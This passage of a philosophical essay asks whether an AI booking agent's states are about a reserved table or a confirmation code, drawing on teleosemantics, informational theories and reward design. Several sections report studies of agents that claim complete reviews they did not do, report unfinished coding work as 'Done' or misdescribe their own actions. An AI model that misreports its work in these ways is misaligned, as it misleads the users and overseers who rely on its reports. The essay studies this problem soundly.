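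The second use also happens in current products. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT once saved memories only during a conversation, usually when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a process it calls dreaming, which compiles memories in the background from past chats. A user's dot has the same memory by text message and in the app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Since dreaming works from chat history, it could pick up a bad evening at the restaurant if the diner complained about it to ChatGPT the next morning. If the diner never mentioned it, the last message about the restaurant in the chat history would be "You have a table at 7 pm."

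Stored notes also go stale, as OpenAI acknowledges. A note written in June that the user is going to Singapore in July will be misleading by August if nobody updates it.

It is harder to tell how much developers use the news in the third way. Anthropic says that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own standard tools, including tools for operating a browser or a desktop, which an agent could use to book a table. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide what counted as a successful run, or whether the runs took place on live websites. If a run counted as a success when a confirmation page appeared, the training would have rewarded link 3. Anthropic also says that the vast majority of tool use involves tools that developers write for their own applications. A model from last year can't have been trained on a booking tool that a restaurant chain wrote last month,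 so whatever it does with that tool has to carry over from other tools.

The Paypers reports that OpenAI wants to learn from real-world use of its wallet during the limited launch. That may only mean that its staff will find out which checkouts cause trouble, and it is not a statement that purchases will train a model. If OpenAI did train on purchases, the most convenient data would probably be the wallet's records of what each user authorised, not information about delivery and returns, which the merchants handle.

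The first two uses add text for the model to process, now or in a later run, and only the third, training, changes the model's parameters. This difference bears on a question that Coelho Mollo and Millière raise in a later blog post about their paper. They ask whether the content in a system that combines a model with memory and tools belongs to the model, to the temporary state of the whole scaffold, to a planning module or to the loop as it runs over time. They also require that a state was selected, through evolution, learning or training, because it carried useful information. Training can clearly select states this way. Memory might too, on a small scale, if the agent notes which methods worked and reuses them. Between bookings, that would also give the agent a little of the reinforcement that Whyte's theory needs. But unless somebody told it how the evenings went, it would keep whichever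 methods produced codes.

### Reports of work that didn't happen

When a restaurant overbooks, the agent's report is false although it fits everything the agent has received. Agents also make false reports when the conversation already contains evidence that contradicts them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents jobs that required them to review files, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Most of these incomplete runs, between 59% and 96% depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. The agent either claimed a complete review, contradicting its own log, or didn't mention the gap. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects than runs where the agent opened every file. The jobs were artificial, but the log shows exactly which files an agent opened.

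Coding work gives examples closer to the booking. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims it studied, or 69.3%, as overstated success. In 110 of the 235, the agent had left part of the job unfinished. One agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new place in the main project, while the request it was supposed to update drew on the contributor's separate copy, so the request was not updated. Another agent reported that all the changes for a new drop-down menu were in place, when other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes.

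In 56 of the claims, the agent inferred a further outcome from an intermediate step or a limited check, like inferring from a booking code that there is a table. The percentage is a share of claims, not of jobs, so these figures show how reports go wrong but not how often agents make false ones. Honest reporting is also easier in coding, because the agent can open the finished page and look, whereas the booking agent can't look into the dining room.

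*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies agent failures that users reported. In 679 reports (10.3%), the agent had misdescribed its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In another 204 reports (3.1%), the agent was wrong about its tools, including a case in which it made a false claim about its ability to send an email. The data cover only failures that users noticed and chose to post about. People who post about agents are probably more annoyed than most users, which would inflate the numbers, but unnoticed failures, such as an undelivered email that the user still believes arrived, would make them too low.

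*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents also claim false successes on simulated benchmarks, where researchers can check the claims against a database. For real restaurant reservations, flights and parcels, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. To measure how often agents report reservations that don't exist, researchers would have to ask the restaurants or the diners.

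## Does connecting a model to real tools change what its states are about?

Connecting a language model to a restaurant's booking system does not change the model's parameters, and the same text still produces the same vectors. But a line of text that used to do nothing can now lead a waiter to put a "reserved" card on a table. Whether this affects what the model's states are about depends on what determines their content. On a historical theory, such as teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what training shaped the state to do, so a new tool makes no difference until the model is trained further. On a dispositional theory, such as success semantics, content depends on what the state would lead to now, so a new tool can change it immediately.

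### Two conditions on reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière have worked out a historical answer for language models. In the version of their paper that a journal published in February 2026, they argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. Information: the state carries information about the thing, through causal connections between them.
2. Selection: the state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

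The information condition is fairly easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, but smoke from a machine at a concert doesn't misrepresent anything. Language models meet the condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text, much as most people can think about uranium without having been near any.

Similar structure isn't enough for reference either. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a 2020 language model, some colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use for colours. The model then gave good codes for other colour words, which suggests that its representations of colours have nearly the same structure as the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't count this similarity as reference, because it is trivial to find some mapping between one set of things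 and another.

Selection makes error possible. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. Pumping blood is therefore a heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed at it. In the same way, if training kept a state because it carried information about tables, the state is in error when it occurs and there is no table.

It is harder to show that language models meet this condition. A model's immediate job is to predict text, and it can do that well or badly regardless of what happens in the restaurant. So Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a further job that the model does *by* predicting text, and that succeeds or fails depending on the world.

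### Training for accuracy

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to behave as they want. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this stage can give the model's states functions that involve the world, and they illustrate it with a simplified case:

1. The developers start with a model that follows instructions reasonably well, but that they have not yet trained for accuracy.
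2. Human judges compare its responses and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else.
3. A method called direct preference optimisation adjusts the model's parameters so that the preferred responses become more probable and the rejected ones less probable, without letting the model drift too far from how it behaved before.

Suppose judges are comparing a model's answers about when a restaurant closes, and they prefer "at ten" to "at midnight" because the restaurant closes at ten. States that carry information about closing times help the model produce the preferred answers, so training strengthens them. Their function is then to carry that information, and the model has made a mistake if it later gives the wrong time. A model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to track the facts, just as a weak heart still has the function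 of pumping blood.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training for helpfulness probably involves the world too, because whether a response helps someone depends on whether it works for them. Such training is closer to the booking agent's situation, although they regard accuracy as the clearest case.

One of the argument's limits matters a lot for agents. "You have a table at 7 pm" is a claim about something that happened a few seconds ago, so no judge can have ranked answers about it during training. The agent can bring only something more general to the booking, such as states that training shaped to carry information about restaurants, tables and times. It would then have to pick out tonight's table by description, perhaps as the table this restaurant is holding for this user.

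Another limit is that judges can only prefer what they believe to be true. If a restaurant's website gives the wrong closing time and every judge relies on it, training strengthens the wrong answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges are trying to reward the truth and usually succeed, so the facts explain most of their preferences. But where the judges' beliefs always match the facts, training alone can't settle whether a state's function is to track the facts or the judges' beliefs.

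They also argue, more tentatively, that a model may acquire functions that involve the world just by learning to predict text. There are far more descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation takes fewer parameters than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whose pieces are on which squares. When Nanda and colleagues altered one of these states to change a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

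Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains such as games, because most conversation lacks fixed rules. A booking system's log is somewhat like a list of game moves, because the system's existing records limit which message can come next. A model that learned to predict such logs might therefore learn to track the restaurant's record. Tracking the table itself would help less, because the table leaves few traces in the log.

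### Borrowed from human judges?

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post, Wojciech Kryszak compares a language model with a PID controller, the kind of simple device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. He points out that engineers also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human judges the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has some very simple content about temperature, since they don't think content requires understanding. But if even such a simple device has content, finding that an agent's states refer to a table would be less interesting than it sounds.

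Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a more general objection. He argues that teleosemantics is convincing when it explains animals without language. A frog that shoots its tongue at shadows goes hungry, so only the frogs whose detectors tracked flies survived and reproduced. But a language model's states survive training when people find its words acceptable, so on his view the model's only connection to the world comes from those people.

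This criticism rests on a different picture of what grounding is. Cojocariu thinks that it begins before language, in an organism's own experience of the things around it. A cat can follow a mouse's position and speed without any words, and in his view without any representations that could be true or false. A child has already met cats when she learns the word "cat", and the word attaches to a pattern that those meetings have left in her. He describes four stages, in which {X} is the pattern of experience, xₒ is a word used for things the child encounters, and x꜀ is the same word used in connection with other words:

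{X} → {X, xₒ} → {X, xₒ, x꜀} → ℛ(xₒ, x꜀)

At the second stage the child can point and say "dog!" At the third she can also say that a dog is an animal that barks. At the fourth she coordinates these two uses, and this coordination is reference, ℛ. Cojocariu holds that the stages can't happen in any other order. Language models start at the third stage and stay there, because they can learn from text how words relate to each other but can't get a history of meeting dogs from it. He concludes that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language.

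He seems to go too far in arguing that any account of referential grounding turns it into one more description, and that descriptions only ever connect to other descriptions. A theory of digestion also consists of words, but stomachs still digest. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that their two conditions describe a relation whose existence doesn't depend on anyone describing it. They would also reject his assumption that grounding has to be an experience, because they are trying to explain content in systems that may have no experiences at all. If he is right that grounding has to be an experience, giving an agent better tools won't help unless acting with them somehow gives it experiences.

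His point about borrowing is harder to dismiss. In reply to a similar worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that people's involvement affects *how* the model's states get their meaning, whereas the grounding problem is about *whether* they have any meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. That seems right but incomplete. A fly feeds a frog whatever anyone thinks about it, but a model's reward can depend on what people believe, since a false answer can earn one if it fools the judges.

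Tools could make a difference here. Suppose developers reward a model when a restaurant's booking server accepts its requests. The server will refuse a party of 30 at a 12-seat restaurant however well the model words the request, and no judge has to evaluate it. The developers still choose the reward, but the server's response determines whether the model receives it. This would answer the part of Cojocariu's objection that concerns judges, though the training would connect the model only to the server, not to the restaurant itself.

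### A robot that taught its model nothing

Developers can also connect a model to the world without training it on what happens there. The standard example is SayCan, a Google robot system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot has a fixed set of skills, such as finding an apple or picking one up. When someone asks for a snack, a language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separate learned component estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the current situation. The system multiplies the two estimates, carries out the skill with the highest product, and repeats until the job is finished.

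Suppose the language model scores "pick up the apple" at 0.6 and "find an apple" at 0.3, but there is no apple in sight, so the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple. According to Google Research's *Towards Helpful Robots*, the system chose the right sequence of skills 84% of the time with PaLM, one of the company's language models, and carried out the instruction successfully 74% of the time.

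*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* compares the robot's skills to the language model's "hands and eyes". Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the wrong impression. Nobody trained the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so its parameters didn't change when the robot dropped something. In their view, the robot's body didn't change what the model's words refer to. Although the paper reports that a better language model improved the robot, the robot's work did not improve the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat vision-language-action models differently because developers train these on the results of physical actions.

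SayCan's language model received a prompt with worked examples, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that examples in a prompt can sometimes give a model's states a temporary function. In the 2023 version of their paper, they doubted that SayCan's prompt could do this, because it was about specifying goals, not factual accuracy. Beliefs and instructions differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while an instruction is supposed to change the world to match it. If someone says "bring an apple" and the robot brings a pear, the robot has failed to follow the instruction, but the instruction isn't false. SayCan's examples show how to split a request into steps, which doesn't teach the model to describe the kitchen correctly.

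This gives a reason to doubt that the prompt trained the model to be accurate, but the model's instructions could still be about apples, since a pear doesn't satisfy them. Direction of fit matters in another way for a booking agent, which writes both instructions and reports. If developers reward it only when its tool calls work, training will tend to improve the states that guide those calls. It will do much less to improve the states behind "You have a table at 7 pm", unless the developers also check whether such reports are true. An agent could become very good at booking tables and still report inaccurately what it had done, which would fit the false reports of finished work that researchers have found among coding agents.

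### The same model, live and in a dry run

To compare the historical and dispositional answers, suppose an agent makes restaurant bookings for users all morning. At noon its developer switches the booking tool to a dry run, in which the software runs as usual and returns a made-up booking code in the normal form, but doesn't contact the restaurant. The model's parameters and instructions don't change. At 11:55 one user asks for a table, and at 12:05 another does. The agent tells both, "You have a table at 7 pm", but only the first user has one.

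On the historical answer, the content of the agent's states does not change at noon. If training gave those states the function of carrying information about tables, the 12:05 report is false. If training gave them only the function of carrying information about codes, both reports are true. The dry run could change the content only if the developers then trained the model on its results.

The dispositional answer depends on what the agent wants. If it wants a seat for the user, its message at 12:05 would succeed only if the restaurant had a table, as at 11:55, so the content stays the same and the report is false. If instead its most basic goal is something close to the agent itself, such as receiving a code, as in the version of success semantics that starts from sensory inclinations, the content changes. The state that leads the agent to send a request is about the restaurant's system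 until noon and about a piece of test software afterward, because the request first succeeds if the restaurant's system accepts it and later if the imitation tool does. The theory gives the same result for a brain that scientists move to a vat.

That is hard to accept. The agent has learned nothing and lost nothing, yet what it represents has changed in a way that removes its mistake. We would normally say that the agent wrongly took itself to be dealing with a restaurant. On this version of the theory, it correctly took itself to be dealing with a program that it had no information about. If the developer sent every other request to the imitation tool, what the agent represents would alternate too.

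The best reply is Whyte's appeal to normal conditions, since a dry run isn't normal. But frequency of use can't be what makes the live tool the normal one, because an agent may make far more test calls than real ones during development. The developers' intentions might make it normal, but then the content comes from outside the agent, which the theory was trying to avoid. Or the circumstances in which the agent learned to book tables might make it normal, in which case the content depends on the agent's history.

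Suppose developers train one copy of a model on live bookings and another on dry runs that return the same messages, with the same rewards in the same order. Training uses only the messages and rewards, so if nothing else differs, the two copies end up with identical parameters. A supporter of the historical answer may still have to say that the copies' states have different contents, which is strange because nobody could tell the models apart by examining or using them.

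A historical theorist can reply that other kinds of representation can also be indistinguishable and yet be about different things. Photographs of identical twins may look exactly alike, but each is a picture of whichever twin stood in front of the camera. However, photographs don't act, and people want the content of an agent's states to help explain what the agent does.

In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states have content, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on those states. The historical answer handles error well, since it lets us say that the 12:05 report is false. It does badly on prediction in the case of the identical copies, because they would respond to every intervention in the same way even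 though their contents differ.

### Learning within a single run

Another objection to the historical answer is that it ignores experience after training. An agent might make real bookings for a year without any change to its parameters, and on this answer that year would not affect what its states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model can learn during a run.

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by von Oswald and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict sequences developed something like a small training process of their own, which runs as they process text. If larger models do the same, examples in the text can select some patterns of activity over others. When the task involves the world, the selected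 patterns may acquire a function that involves the world. This function is temporary, because the model loses what it learned this way when the run ends.

Connecting a model to real tools could change what its states are about without further training by the developers, provided that the agent learns the results of its actions. For example, an agent might book dinners for a company over several days in one long run, using a web form for some bookings and email for others, with the diners writing back afterwards. If web bookings at one restaurant keep failing to produce a table and the agent switches to email, its states for "reliable way to book" have been shaped partly by whether real tables were there.

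In the dry-run case, the model gets no sign of the switch, since the messages are the same before and after noon. In a run that started in the morning, the model's states might keep the function they got from real bookings and so misrepresent the afternoon's dry runs. The more made-up codes the run collected, the weaker the case would be that its states still had that function. A run that started after noon would have only dry runs in its own history. On this view the content could change gradually, which is easier to believe than a sudden change at noon.

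When the agent reads "we had nowhere to sit", it may simply infer that the web form is unreliable, using what it learned about complaints in training. That inference wouldn't give its states a new function, just as a detective doesn't acquire one by working out that a witness is lying. It is also unclear whether the agent's states undergo selection. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state's carrying information helped the system to persist or reproduce. A pattern of activity that lasts for one run doesn't obviously meet that requirement, unless being kept for the next step counts as persistence.

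### Which part of the agent has the content?

It becomes less clear which component's history matters as a run gets longer and involves more software. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question in the blog post but don't settle it. They suggest that AI systems may need a modular theory, in which different components get content from their own histories, functions and roles in the larger system. The booking agent illustrates how this might work.

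Training changed the model's parameters, so they have the longest history. But the same parameters serve a very large number of users, and nothing in them is about tonight's table for this particular diner. At most they contain something general, for instance that restaurants which issue codes usually keep tables. The vectors computed during one run can be about tonight because they respond to tonight's messages. If these vectors have functions, they get most of them from the parameters, much as one firing of a neuron gets its function from how the neuron evolved and developed. So it may be a mistake to choose between the model and the run, since both help determine what the vectors are about.

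The content of these states may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model could track features that matter for prediction, reward or control, and that these might divide up the world in unfamiliar ways. A booking agent might use the same state for every request that has gone through, whether for a table, a taxi or a refund. There might then be no good answer to whether that state is about the record or the table, because training never gave the agent a reason to separate them.

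The scaffold's memory raises a different problem, because a note such as "table booked, 7 pm" outlasts the run in which it was written. Suppose the developers replace the model overnight, and the new model reads the note in the morning and reminds the user about dinner. If content belongs only to models, the note had the content the old model gave it and now has whatever content the new model gives it. It seems more natural to say that the agent still has the same note about the same table. That favours attributing the content to the scaffold together with whichever model it is using.

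This choice also affects the dry-run case. The objection to the dispositional answer was that the content changed at noon when nothing in the agent had. But the developer's switch was a setting in the scaffold. If the agent includes its scaffold, then something in the agent did change, so the change in content is less surprising. This reply depends on the switch being in the scaffold, however. If the restaurant's own server had gone into test mode at noon, the agent, scaffold included, would not have changed.

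Finally, the content might depend on the history of a line of models. Developers can collect the logs of one model's work, keep the successful runs and train the next model on them. This is the closest parallel to the evolution of hearts, since states in the later model exist partly because of what similar states did in the earlier one. The later model could then have states whose function is to track tables, even before it had booked anything itself. But if the developers identified successful runs by their booking codes, they would keep the afternoon's dry-run logs along with the morning's live ones, and the next model would learn partly from bookings that no restaurant had received.

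## Is the agent's state about the booked table or about the confirmation message?

Booking codes and reserved tables usually occur together, so training that makes an agent's states correlate with one will mostly make them correlate with the other. That makes it hard to say which of the two the states are about. Philosophers have debated the same problem in much simpler creatures for decades.

The T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain reliably fire when there is a worm in front of the toad. A worm affects these cells only by casting a worm-shaped image on the retina, and the cells respond to those images just as reliably. So it is unclear whether the firing means something like "there's a worm", as we would like to say, or is about the image on the retina. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses the toad to explain why appealing to function doesn't settle the matter. The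 toad has a mechanism whose function is to make the cells fire in response to worms. It does this by making them fire in response to worm-shaped images, so it has that function too. If content depends on function, the firing could be about either.

Whether the agent's state is about the table or the message is an instance of the distality problem. Hardly anyone accepts that animals represent their retinas. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects rather than light waves or retinal images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people. If you represented a chair across the room as a stream of light, you wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

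A separate question is which property the toad's state attributes to the worm. The firing might mean that there is a worm, that there is something to eat, or that a small, long object is moving lengthwise. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this vertical indeterminacy and the distality problem horizontal indeterminacy. The booking agent has both problems. Its note might describe the table as reserved or as somewhere for the user to eat, but settling that would not tell us whether the note was about the table or the code.

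When an agent's only evidence of success comes from software, the confirmation code has the same role as the retinal image. But the table doesn't cause the code, so a theory can't get from the agent's note to the table just by tracing the note's causes, as it can with the toad and the worm. It has to trace them back to the restaurant's record and then go forward from the record to the table, and this affects every proposed solution.

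### The strongest correlation

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 bookings, and that it writes "table booked" in its notes whenever a code arrives and never otherwise. The results, with invented numbers, are:

| | Staff hold a table | No table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code arrives | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| No code | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Informational theories of content try to explain what a state represents using only statistics like these. On Usher's 2001 theory, a state R represents a thing S if (1) S makes R more probable than any other thing does, and (2) R is a better sign of S than any other state is. The probability of the note is 1 given a code, but only 940/950, or 0.99, given a held table. The table therefore fails the first condition, and on this theory the note is about the code.

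Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that such theories will usually go wrong in this way, giving a definite answer at the wrong distance. They call this the wrong distality attribution problem. One of their examples is the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. A network there may fire when a face is in view, but its activity will normally correlate even more strongly with activity in the thalamus, at an earlier stage of vision. The theory then implies that the network represents another part of the brain. Excluding brain states wouldn't be enough, because the network's activity would still correlate more strongly with face-looking things than with faces.

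If the scaffold sometimes cut a code out of a long conversation before the model processed it, the agent's note would correlate more closely with the codes the model received than with those the restaurant sent. The note would then be about something inside the agent's own software, and not even about the restaurant's code.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are. Predators avoid some harmless droneflies because they look like honeybees. If droneflies were common enough, a predator's "bee" state could be wrong more often than right, but in some versions of this case an informational theory implies that the state is about droneflies. The predator's behaviour would then make no sense, since it has no reason to avoid a harmless meal. Similarly, if fraudulent listings filled a booking site and most codes came without a table, we would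 want to say that the agent was usually wrong about its tables, not that its notes had stopped being about tables.

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, agrees that a state often doesn't represent what it correlates with most strongly. An animal's internal state may correlate more strongly with a pattern of shadow on its retina than with predators, but it is more plausibly about predators. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that function could explain this, because a state might have the function of representing something distal even though it correlates better with something near. They admit that if function explains what the state represents, it is no longer clear what the correlations contribute.

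### Following the causes back

Karen Neander's theory combines function with causes. In her sense, a system responds to something if that thing causes it to do something else, and a perceptual state is about whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing it. To deal with nearer causes, she added a second condition. According to the encyclopedia, a state R is about a distal thing C, and not a proximal one, if:

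1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the proximal thing, that was because responding to the proximal thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The toad responds to worm-shaped images as a means of responding to worms, not the other way around, so the firing is about something in front of the toad.

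By this test, the agent's note is about the restaurant's record rather than the code, because the agent responds to records by responding to codes. The test can't make the note about the table. Neander argued that selection can't favour a system for a sensitivity it never had, so she denied that a frog's visual cells represent food. The cells respond to small, dark, moving things, and a fly's nutritional value doesn't affect them. Similarly, if no table has ever caused a note, training can't have favoured the agent's notes for responding to tables.

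One option is to drop the requirement that a state be caused by what it is about. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts Neander's theory with probabilistic theories, on which a state can be about something if it has the function of covarying with it. Tables and notes do covary, because both depend on the record. An account of perception may also need to drop the causal requirement. The encyclopedia reports Ganson's objection that people judge distance partly from visual cues that are statistically related to it but not caused by it. On a probabilistic theory, the note could be about the table if training kept the notes that covaried with codes *because* they also covaried with tables. To find out whether it did, we would need to know what training rewarded.

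Tracing the causes back also raises the question of where to stop. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that snap at red insects because they need potassium. By Neander's test, the toad's state would be about potassium, but she wanted perceptual states to represent visible surfaces, not hidden properties. The booking has a similar problem. The restaurant's system creates a record only because it lists a free table, and it lists the table because the manager opened Friday evening for bookings. If responding to the record is a means of responding to the manager's decision, the agent's note might be about the decision.

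### Many routes to one thing

Fred Dretske approached the problem by asking how many ways a creature has of detecting something. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the low-oxygen mud they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made a mistake only if their internal state is about the mud rather than the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing determined which it was about, because the magnets are the bacteria's only way of finding the mud. Similarly, if an agent can learn about its bookings only from confirmation codes, nothing seems to determine whether its state is about the booking or the code.

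It is easier to argue that a state is about an outside object when the object can trigger it in more than one way. Garson describes a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which triggers the same internal state. It would be arbitrary to say that the state is about the sight, since the sound works just as well, so the natural answer is that it is about the snake. A critic could still insist that the state is about "this sight or that sound". Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs, such as a smell, so no fixed list of signs gives the state's content.

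An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Loewer's objection that an animal stops learning when it dies, and by then its list of signs is complete. Garson answers that this doesn't matter, because the mechanism's function was to respond to whatever signs learning might recruit, not to that particular list.

The list of signals that can lead a language model to write "table booked" is at least as open as the rat's. The model can write it after receiving a code, a text from the manager or a photograph of a reservation book. It can do so even when the wording is new to it, without further training. These signals all arrive as text or images, but they need not share any spelling. "See you at seven!" and "Reserva confirmada" have only their meaning in common. Anyone who claims that the note is about a kind of message therefore has to define that kind by its meaning,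 which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

However, when an agent gets information by several routes, Dretske's argument makes its state about only the nearest thing those routes have in common. The code, the confirmation email and the booking status page all come from the restaurant's record. If those are the agent's only sources, the argument implies that its state is about the record rather than the messages or the table.

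Schulte's own proposal relies on constancy mechanisms, which let an animal keep track of a stable feature while its sensory input varies. As a tennis ball comes towards you, it seems to stay about the same size although its image on your retina grows. Many different images can produce the same state, so Schulte argues that only the ball qualifies as the state's normal cause. He adds that the content should be the most natural cause, meaning the one we can describe without a long string of "or"s. If several causes are equally natural, it should be the most immediate of them. In the potassium case, this makes the content "there's a red speck".

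Garson prefers Dretske's solution. He points out that constancy mechanisms are one way of having many routes to the same thing, so Schulte's argument supports Dretske's broader requirement equally well. He also thinks the rule against strings of "or"s is ad hoc, whereas Dretske needs only the observation that some animals learn new signs. As Garson recognises, Schulte means to explain only perception, which may justify the narrower requirement.

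Two of the agent's possible abilities look like constancy. Treating differently worded confirmations alike, as we recognise a word in different people's handwriting, lets the agent track the message. To track the table, it would have to allow for the conditions in which a message arrives, much as we see white paper as white both in daylight and in a dim room. For example, the agent might learn that a restaurant oversells on Fridays and give its Friday codes less weight. Its confidence would then be a better guide to whether a table is really reserved than the codes are. Even so, Schulte's preference for the most immediate cause would favour the record over the table, which isn't a cause of the note at all.

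### What explains success

Dretske, Neander and Schulte all begin with what produces a state. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, emphasises what the state is used for. A frog's prey signal guides its tongue, and in the past the tongue did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped. Light and retinal images don't feed a frog, so on Millikan's theory the signal means that there is frog food.

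According to the earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry, it is not clear that this excludes the nearer links, since a frog can't catch a fly unless light from the fly reaches its eye. Artiga answers on behalf of theories like Millikan's that we should hold the signal fixed and ask what else explains the success. Once the signal has occurred, the light is no longer needed, but the fly still has to be there. In the same way, once the agent has written its note, stopped searching and told the user, the code is no longer needed, but the table still has to be there. This approach suits the booking better than the others because it doesn't require the table to cause the note.

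It can make content too specific, though. A frog benefits from a fly only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is nearby, yet the frog's signal surely doesn't mean all that. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive nothing that carries information about infections or crows. Her reply may be less convincing for an AI agent, because the text it receives can carry information about almost anything that might spoil a dinner, including a kitchen fire.

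Shea also connects content with success. We could trace the agent's behaviour from the text it receives to its next tool call without mentioning tables. On his view, content adds an explanation of how the system manages its task in its surroundings. He imagines a device that turns two groups of shapes on a screen into a third. The number of shapes in the third group is the product of the numbers in the other two, while its total area is the sum of their areas. If children use the device to learn multiplication, its states represent numbers. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink a job needs, its states represent areas, although the device works the same way in both cases.

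By this reasoning, the same agent's state could have different contents in different jobs. A company that runs a booking site might use the agent to check that the server issues valid codes. The agent could succeed at that job even if the dining room were overbooked, but it would not have succeeded for a diner who arrived to find no table.

Shea's later theory is more demanding. According to the encyclopedia, he expects three things of a system with representations. First, it produces an outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Second, selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has stabilised that outcome, though a designer's purpose can sometimes replace these. Third, its internal states stand in useful relations to the environment. The booking agent could meet the first requirement by trying 7.30 or another restaurant when a booking fails.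 It meets the third, since the chance of a table is 0.97 when it has written its note and 0.33 when it hasn't. If we accept the developers' purpose in place of stabilisation, the note is about tables, but only because the developers wanted tables. Otherwise, what the note is about depends on the agent's training.

### Two ways to reward the same bookings

The 1,000 bookings show how much the choice of reward matters. In one scheme, software rewards the agent whenever a code arrives. In the other, the developers ask each diner whether there was a table, and reward the agent if the answer is yes. The chance of a reward is then:

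| | No code | Code | No table | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows the code | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Reward follows the diner's report | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |

When the reward depends on the code, the agent earns it for 940 of the 950 bookings with a table and 30 of the 50 without one. When it depends on the diner's report, the agent earns it for 940 of the 970 confirmed bookings and 10 of the 30 unconfirmed ones.

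Whether the agent is rewarded for receiving a confirmation code or for the diner's report of a table, a code and a table each make reward more likely. We therefore can't use correlation with reward to identify which one the agent's state is about. We have to ask whether each still affects the chance of reward once we know about the other. If the reward depends on the code, a booking with a code earns it whether or not there is a table, so the table doesn't help explain the reward. If it depends on the diner's report, a booking with a table earns it whether or not a code arrived. If a state's content is whatever explains the agent's success, this favours the code in the first case and the table in the second.

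This conclusion depends on the 40 bookings in which the code and the table did not occur together. Developers who trained the agent only on the other 960 would give exactly the same rewards under either scheme, so the rewards would not favour the table over the code.

The calculation also assumes that the ten diners who had a table but no code turned up anyway. More realistically, the agent would tell them that the booking had failed, and they would stay at home. Then no booking without a code would earn a reward. A code would raise the chance of a reward from 0 to 0.97 and a table would raise it from 0 to 0.99, so the two would barely differ. Artiga's method still separates them, because among the 970 cases in which the agent wrote its note, the 940 with a table succeeded and the 30 without one failed.

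Adding up the rewards doesn't settle the question either. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature called Democritus with a detector that makes it grab orange, round things, most of which are peaches. He shows that the detector brings Democritus the same total benefit whether we describe it as detecting peaches or as detecting orange, round things, because we have only relabelled the same events. Likewise, the agent's notes are right in all 1,000 cases if we treat them as signs of codes, and in 960 if we treat them as signs of tables, with 30 false alarms and ten misses, but the total reward is the same. The case for the table therefore depends on accepting that content is what explains the reward, and Martínez's sums don't support that step by themselves.

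The most doubtful assumption is that the diner's report, which is itself a message, is always accurate. If some diners answered "yes" without going, the answer would predict the reward perfectly and the table would not, just as the code predicted it better than the table did in the first scheme. The reports could matter to the developers because they are usually true, but so could the codes. The second scheme has an advantage only because a diner who has sat at the table, or been turned away, can know much more about it than a booking server can.

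### Phoning the restaurant

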